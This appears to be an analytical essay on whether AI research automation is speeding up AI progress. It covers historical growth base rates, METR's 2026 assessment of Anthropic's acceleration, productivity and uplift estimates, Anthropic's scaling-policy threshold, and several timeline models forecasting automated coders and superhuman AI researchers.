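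Hanson's dates are less reliable than his growth rates. The predicted date of the next change ranges from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on how long regimes are assumed to last. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it got the doubling time of the industrial regime almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the date when that regime takes over at 2060 instead of 2020.

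History may not contain separate regimes at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could reflect continuous acceleration. But the date at which an accelerating curve reaches infinite growth depends on the data used. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, that date falls between 1700 and 2000 when the curve is fitted to the years 0 to 500, around 2100 when fitted to 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century when fitted to 1300 to 1950. A 1960 paper in *Science* extrapolated world population in the same way. Its title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

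AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, conducted the largest survey of individual technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The survey looked for single advances worth at least a century of progress at the previous rate. Twelve of 38 trends (32%) had at least one that stood out clearly, such as the first nuclear weapons or the first transatlantic telegraph.

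The yearly rate of large, clear jumps again depends on the method. The average across trends is about 0.1% a year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower rate, about 0.02%, because some trends include thousands of years with little data. Of the data points that set new records, 1.4% were large, clear jumps. Reasoning models set about seven ECI records a year, so that figure would imply roughly a 9% chance of such a jump each year.

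These rates are probably all too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It began with about ninety suggestions, many from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). The sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities* has a problem too. A commenter from the AI Impacts team compared the post's list with the group's own and found clear jumps in three of the seven cases on both lists. But the post's list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and a broad field has many more chances to contain a jump.

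Whether a trend has a break can also depend on the curve the researcher expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps equal to at least ten years of progress when compared with straight or exponential trends, but none when compared with a hyperbola. A smooth curve could likewise fit the ECI without a break in 2024.

Jumps worth a century of progress are the wrong thing to count. At 14 points a year, an ECI model would have to exceed the trend by 1,400 points to qualify. The 4.7-point jump that came with reasoning models was worth about nine months at the old rate, so the survey would not have counted the one recent break that changed AI forecasts.

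Changes in slope are more relevant, and they seem to be common. Grace (2020), reviewing the same survey, counted relatively sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose 0.4 degrees a year until researchers found a new class of materials, and 5.7 degrees a year afterward. In 14 of the 15 trends, such a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should think it more likely that the rate of progress has changed too.

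The closest comparison is AI's recent record, which has one apparent break in the ECI in four years, or about a 25% chance of a break each year. A single event can't support a precise rate, and that break came while people still did most of the research. Depending on which cases they choose and what unit they count in, a forecaster could defend a yearly chance anywhere from 0.02% to 25%. Base rates are a good reason not to treat the current trend as permanent, but they can't determine the weights in the table.

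## Evidence from AI companies that progress has sped up

Public scores can't show a break in the trend until several models later, and they leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. AI companies have scores for those models, as well as records of how their staff spend their time and estimates of how much computing power each new method saves. Most of what outsiders learned from such data in 2026 came from Anthropic, which published some of its figures and let METR examine many others.

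### One model above the line

Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line through the scores up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only about 1 point above the line.

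A single release like Mythos Preview can make progress appear to speed up sharply if the forecaster puts the break in the trend shortly before it. If the trend changed at Opus 4.6, the extra 5.8 points built up over two months, which adds about 35 points a year to the slope. If it changed at Opus 4.5, released the previous November, they built up over four and a half months, which adds only about 16. In Anthropic's fits, moving the break from Opus 4.6 back to Opus 4.5 cut the speed-up from 4.3 times to 1.9 times.

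Opus 4.7's score suggests that the pace may not have changed. Mythos Preview was probably larger than the Opus models, and a larger model can score above the trend once without later models improving any faster. In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would last. It had also interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and attributed those gains to human research done without significant help from AI.

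Mowshowitz considers it valid to conclude from the public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding scores for later, unreleased models, which outsiders have only because of METR, rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its own forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.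 METR dated each of them by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

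The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions behind the scale, such as how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would barely change a forecast based on the old trend line.

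The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the benchmarks are becoming less informative as Anthropic's models approach the maximum score on more of them.

Judging by the AECI alone, progress has likely sped up, but "about twice as fast" is only one of several reasonable estimates. METR's team also had other evidence, most of which is secret.

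### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster.

METR published a table of information that it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to what a forecaster would need for the feedback condition. The most useful data for predicting the next break therefore now exist in some form, but only a few people outside the company have seen them.

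METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing the evidence in full would let other people check METR's reasoning, but they might well reach different conclusions.

METR was fairly open about its possible conflicts of interest. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

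None of this gives much reason to think that METR exaggerated. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that until then AI companies had supplied most of the information about their own technology. An outside team with eleven weeks of access is a big improvement. But while the 1.9 figure comes from a published analysis, the broader judgment of "about twice" is expert testimony, and a forecaster should probably give it error bars as wide as METR's.

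### How much of the speed-up came from AI

The cause of the speed-up matters as much to a forecaster as its size, because a speed-up that came from hiring people or buying chips would not make the next doubling easier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own compute figures, and by a rough calculation, the extra growth needed would have been too large for METR to miss. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the public index. Multiplying a slope of 13.6 points a year by 1.9 adds about 12 points a year. If an AECI point is worth about the same as a point on the public index, Anthropic's training compute would have had to grow by a further factor of 6.6 every year, in addition to its usual growth.

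Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI because compute for experiments also grew. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which is about training compute. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution, since one could credit AI with the extra experiments if AI was the reason for buying the chips. It still matters for the forecast, because better AI alone doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will get the same increase in chips next year.

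METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors probably had a large role in late 2025. The latter fits Anthropic's statement that people, not AI, had produced the gains in Mythos Preview. But METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

In an interview, one researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far seems to come mainly from AI assistance. If that is right, most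 of the effect of full automation is still to come, and the doubled pace is a poor guide to its size.

A sceptic would most want to examine METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year, because a shortage of chips for experiments or a limit on useful parallel work would show up in the kind of internal data METR saw. The analysis is redacted, so outsiders know only that METR looked for such a bottleneck and did not see one.

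### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has its own definition of when AI has sped up its research dramatically. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, the threshold has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
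2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Over the year, Anthropic reported getting closer to this threshold. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short" of a doubling. In its August risk report, it said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code entering the company's products and tools. About six weeks before METR's assessment, the report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By early November, Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

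The private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

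METR had objected more strongly to the previous report. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying heavily on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly for forecasting, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

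Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it has depends on how one reads the second condition. The table shows how fast progress would be with AI's contribution alone, for different shares of the speedup that AI might be responsible for, where 1 is the old pace.

| Overall pace | If AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% of it |
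|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

If AI's contribution has to double the pace by itself, the overall pace must reach at least 2.25, even with the larger share. That is above METR's central estimate but well within its interval. If the overall pace has to double and AI has to be the main reason, METR's central estimates are enough or very nearly enough.

The baseline is also uncertain. The threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, but METR compared the present with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. METR notes that part of this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look bigger. Cotra's reading and "imminently" both seem reasonable, and the difference between them is well within the measurement error.

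### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's most widely repeated figure is that its engineers merged eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, worked out what the eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose that researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on code before AI, that code output has grown by a factor $M$, and that AI does nothing for the rest of their work. In a common economic model, a researcher's total output then grows by

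$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

if half of the time went to code.

This model assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, but the result hardly changes if the two complement each other more strongly. Kwa's calculation allows researchers to shift their time toward whatever is most useful, and the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how well code can substitute for other research work.

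| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent on code | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Code output could then have grown eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce eight times as much code. The two effects almost exactly cancel when code output grows 7.4 times, which happens to be close to eight.

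The assumption about quality is the weak point. In METR's early trial, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for each task. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of total output falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include drawing a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.

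Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 per researcher, adding that colleagues at METR disagree with the modeling. Research also depends on compute, so it speeds up by less than this uplift. With Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, an uplift of 2.8 would make research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling is therefore consistent with each researcher producing more than twice as much.

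### What staff report and what trials measure

Anthropic has also polled its employees. In an informal poll with 130 responses in spring 2026, technical staff put the uplift from Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average, compared with having no AI. In October polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer for the best internal model was about twelvefold. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

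Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post considers this very unlikely. Someone answering a poll is probably thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, and may forget how little it helps with the others.

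Trials give smaller estimates of the speedup. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with it (interval: 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits, but both intervals include no effect.

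The later results are probably too low. Developers who gain the most from AI are often unwilling to give it up for half of their tasks, so the experiment loses them and the tasks AI helps with most. The trials also tested older models on other people's software, so they are better evidence that workers misjudge their own speed than of how fast Anthropic's researchers worked in October 2026. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion as the developers in the first trial, their fourfold estimate would correspond to an actual gain of about 2.8-fold. That happens to match Kwa's simplest estimate, but the error may differ for people with better tools and more practice.

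Even if the poll were accurate, the effect of uplift on overall progress would be uncertain, because estimates of the conversion differ widely. In April, Anthropic observed a fourfold uplift and estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times that, or roughly fortyfold. By that estimate, a twelvefold uplift would speed up progress 1.6 times, whereas using Tadepalli's exponents gives a 3.9-fold speedup in research.

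Cotra works backward from METR's result and gets a figure in between. AI capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms requires experiments as well as labor, and Cotra assumes the two matter about equally. Labor then has to speed up four- to ninefold, which is the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because several months of faster progress have already used up easier ideas.

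A tenfold uplift is close to the twelvefold uplift in the October polls, a match Cotra finds surprisingly good. But Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 for the second quarter. For both to be right, uplift would have had to quadruple in a few months, unless AI had become much more useful for non-coding work, which Kwa's estimate leaves out. By Cotra's method, an uplift of 2.5 would make capability improve only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast. So either uplift rose extremely quickly over the summer, or labor matters more than Cotra assumes, or the pace has risen by less than METR thinks.

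### OpenAI's computing bill and the industry's revenue

OpenAI's figures are stronger evidence that its researchers use AI than that AI makes them more productive. The share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July, so it must have started at 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. By Cunningham and colleagues' indirect method, a 1% share means that each extra index point raised research effort by at most 0.3%. Self-sustaining acceleration would require 15% per point.

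By this method, feedback through running AI models was negligible at OpenAI at the start of 2026 and could have been up to a hundred times stronger by July. A long historical average would miss nearly all of that change. However, the much slower growth in OpenAI's experiments per researcher suggests that spending can rise faster than its usefulness.

Revenue is another possible sign, because customers pay more for more capable models. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

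For example, if one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A capability index that follows whichever company is ahead could speed up in the same way if a company on a steeper trend takes the lead. This is a reason to prefer METR's comparison of Anthropic with its own past.

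### More automation at the same pace

Uplift can also be large and growing without progress speeding up, because ideas get harder to find. This is the basis of Naam's objection that AI may only be keeping progress at its old pace, and Jones's equation shows how quickly the effect could appear.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. Suppose, for simplicity, that both exponents in the equation are one. If AI doubles total research effort overnight and effort then goes back to tripling each year, algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before. The faster progress uses up the easier ideas, so the speedup falls to 1.4 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year. A one-time gain in productivity therefore speeds up progress only temporarily.

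Keeping the pace of progress doubled is much more demanding, because research effort has to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If added staff and chips still triple effort each year, AI has to triple it again. AI that at first doubles the effort staff and chips provide would have to multiply it by six after one year and by eighteen after two.

AI may also have to make up for slower growth in other inputs. If growth in staff and chips began to only double research effort each year, AI would have to raise it by a further 50% each year to keep the old pace. After about three and a half years, AI would be multiplying research effort by four, but the capability curve would still be straight. A company that reports a fourfold uplift has therefore not shown that its progress has sped up.

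METR's evidence is more useful here than the uplift figures because it concerns the pace of progress. If Anthropic's pace stayed near double for a year, AI's contribution must have kept growing, or another input must have grown faster than usual, because the effect of a single good idea or new coding tool would have faded by now. The strength of this argument depends on the AECI, though, and under the least favorable assumptions about its scale, there is hardly any acceleration.

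### Signs that would come before a bend

Capability scores are among the last measures to reflect the automation of AI research. AI first has to change how researchers work, then the experiments they run, and then the methods they discover, before the company trains a model with those methods. A forecaster who wants more warning has to track these earlier changes.

In Kwa's model, the same eightfold rise in code could mean that researchers now spend anywhere from 17% to 83% of their time on code. If the share is near 17%, other work has become the bottleneck, and faster coding will add little from now on. If it is near 83%, code is replacing other kinds of work, and better coding models can keep speeding up research. A survey of how researchers divide their time would help distinguish these cases long before any benchmark could. Time use is one of the easiest things to measure, and Anthropic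 could publish the results without revealing technical secrets.

Estimates of algorithmic progress would be more direct. A company that tests new methods in small experiments can estimate how much compute they save before it trains its next large model. If those savings started to accumulate faster without a matching increase in staff or chips, the capability curve would probably steepen afterward. METR saw such estimates at Anthropic but could not publish them. Small tests can mislead about methods that help mainly at large scale, so the estimates would still need checking against the finished models.

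The date when staff get access to a new model is also informative, because the model can start speeding up research as soon as they use it, while the public sees it only at release, if ever. If companies keep their best models internal for longer, public scores will lag further behind the feedback they are supposed to reveal. METR showed that a company can disclose these dates and scores without disclosing the model.

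Surveys could be much better. METR's review of the February report recommended larger samples, more finely graded answers and less suggestive framing, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Asking the same people the same question every few months would also help. A consistent bias would then distort estimates of the level of uplift but would mostly cancel out of estimates of its growth, and growth determines whether a faster pace can last.

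Toner and colleagues warned in January that new evidence may not settle the dispute over automated research, and the reaction to METR's assessment illustrates why. People who expect runaway progress can see the doubled pace as its beginning, since AI achieved it while still unable to do the most important work alone. Those who expect bottlenecks can attribute the doubling to faster coding on easily checked tasks, with the hard part of research still to come. Both groups predicted that AI assistance would speed up research before full automation, so the speedup gives neither much reason to change their minds.

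The bottleneck and runaway views differ on what happens once AI does nearly all the coding. On the bottleneck view, researchers should spend more and more of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results, and progress should slow toward its earlier rate within a year or so. On the runaway view, AI should begin to choose the experiments too, and progress should keep accelerating even if hiring and chip purchases level off. Anthropic and OpenAI could check both predictions against records they already keep.

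## Models that build the feedback into the forecast

To turn the evidence from Anthropic into a date, a forecaster has to assume something about how AI's contribution to research will grow. Some forecasters build that assumption into a simulation. They specify how research improves AI and how better AI adds to research, and a computer calculates the resulting capability curve year by year. How much the curve bends depends on the feedback they assumed.

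### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is the origin of this approach. It built on a 2020 report in which Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI to match the human brain, and when someone would have that much. Cotra's median was 2050. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it, Davidson kept the brain-based requirement but let AI help with the research before reaching it. The model works in a loop:

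1. The forecaster sets the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all research tasks, and the smaller amount needed for an AI that can do 20% of them.
2. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives the effective compute of the best current AI.
3. The position of that AI between the two levels gives the share of software and hardware research tasks it can do.
4. AI labor, human labor and compute for experiments combine into a total amount of research.
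5. Jones's equation converts the research into better technology, which raises effective compute, and the calculation returns to step 2.

The model outputs a year for every level of automation, so it forecasts both how quickly AI takes over the work and when it finishes. The speed depends most on the gap set in step 1. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows 11-fold a year, the rate that follows from Genewein and colleagues' figures, AI crosses the gap in 3.8 years without feedback. If automation doubles the pace of algorithmic progress halfway across (on a logarithmic scale), the crossing takes 3.2 years.

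With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034.

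### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses METR's time horizon as its reference point instead of the human brain. In its December 2025 model, the horizon depends on effective compute rather than the calendar date. This is close to the remedy Lucas proposed, because the relation between compute and ability could still hold after AI research is automated, even if the yearly pace of progress changes.

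The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecaster guesses what time horizon such a system would need, and the model calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that horizon. The model allows for slowing growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up the research, and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last.

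Coding is only part of research, so the second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. How long this stage takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the project.

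In the third stage AI improves itself without human researchers. Faster coding matters less and less because compute limits experiments, so the outcome depends mainly on whether the AI's taste, its skill at choosing experiments, improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the median values that Eli Lifland chose, each doubling of effective compute makes the AI's choice of experiments 1.19 times as valuable but further progress 1.24 times as hard. Better taste alone is not quite enough to sustain acceleration at these values, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before.

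The two figures are so close that small changes reverse the result. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's ranges, successive doublings get faster. Extra compute can also sustain progress when taste alone can't, so the model gives a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years.

Most of these numbers have little data behind them. The AI Futures Project says that only some are based on evidence and the rest are intuitive guesses.

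With median settings, the team's new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 forecast from the *AI 2027* model that extended the trend in time horizons. About two of those years came from giving early automation less effect. In the old model, AI that doubled research output also doubled the pace of progress forever, which ignored that ideas get harder to find. A bug also overstated how much AI systems would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Assuming slower growth in chips and staff, counting compute for experiments, and revising estimates (mostly of how time horizons grow) each added about a year.

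### How the dates have moved

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models had kept to METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

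The team had never been comfortable choosing a horizon. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the finish line, revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. If $u$ is the present uplift, $U$ the uplift at which AI can replace the coders, and $d$ the doubling time, the wait is

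$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

The first row of the table below gives Kokotajlo's medians. Each other row changes one of those numbers to another value from the update. Time is counted from August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
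| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The forecast now depends much less on the threshold, which was the main problem with time horizons, and more on present uplift, which is hard to measure. The uplift estimates of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey, and 1.04, from METR's later trial of programmers, give dates more than two and a half years apart.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August forecasts had given this very little chance. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

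In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November the whole team forecast that one would probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist by the end of that year.

Part of the new forecast comes from filtering the old model's simulations. The team kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 and looked at what happened next.

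| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the full model | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first four methods extend curves and all five rely heavily on figures from one company. Few simulations pass the filter, and those that do combine unusual parameter values. If something the model leaves out caused the surprise, their later course is of little use for forecasting. The team looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. It also found that requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May makes the filtered dates later, because the simulations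 that reach 1.7 in November usually get there faster.

The filter also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that it caused less than half, the figure to match is below 1.45, and much less of the August model needs explaining away. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli also objects that the model treats the move from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field as one more stage of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think that stage needs data from outside AI research, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that stage.

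Davidson's reaction was more measured than the team's. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moved strongly toward earlier automation but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward. The evidence suggests to him that better models add far more research labor than he had thought. It is less informative about whether that labor will keep producing progress, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems a more reasonable response to one redacted assessment than treating 2027 as the expected date.

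### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa tried to get by with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa doesn't use time horizons at all. One equation describes how algorithmic efficiency $S$ improves, and the other gives the share $f$ of research tasks that AI can do:

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big).$$

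$L$ is the number of human researchers and $C$ is compute. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining share $1-f$, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labor as it would if people still did everything. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the automated share $f$ rises from there. The exponent $\beta$ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

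Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, that efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that growth in compute and staff would slow from about 2029. The median date for 99% automation is mid-2032 in one part of the note and late 2032 in another. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

That very large change comes from deliberately cautious assumptions. Kwa assumes that ability doesn't grow superexponentially and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another. AI's share of the work follows an S-curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a definite date. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

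That choice changes the dates in Kwa's own equations. With values near the middle of his ranges, AI's share reaches 95% in spring 2030 and 99% around the start of 2033. With a ceiling of 105%, full automation would arrive in spring 2030, more than two and a half years before the 99% date. The other big difference is the shape of the time-horizon curve. Kokotajlo's December median for an automated coder was 2029 if horizons grew superexponentially and 2034 if they grew exponentially from the same starting pace. Kwa found that varying how sharply the curve bends could move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049.

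Kwa also doesn't model research taste as a separate skill, so his model has nothing like the third stage, in which better judgment multiplies the value of every experiment. But he lets compute make up for a shortage of labor somewhat more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which brings his date forward.

Feedback has little effect on Kwa's date. In the same middle-of-the-range calculation, removing all of AI's contribution to research delays 99% automation by less than a year. This is because the exponent on labor is about 0.2, so a hundred times as much labor makes research only 2.5 times as fast, and most of the growth in research comes from compute. Cotra's rough calculation in November weighted labor and compute about equally, so the same increase in labor would make research ten times as fast.

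Kwa's model forecasts what happens if AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace and gradually takes over tasks, with a modest feedback loop added. In the middle of its ranges, efficiency growth slows slightly during 2026. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress doubled is hard to reconcile with that slowdown. Kwa had warned against putting much weight on the exact dates and had written up the model in about 15 hours.

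### Extending the acceleration itself

In November Cotra made a much shorter argument. If AI already speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, Cotra reasons, they work as if in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. They will build better AI sooner, which will speed them up more. Cotra states the result in the essay's subtitle, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the simplest version of the idea, in which a twofold speed-up is followed by a fourfold one and then an eightfold one.

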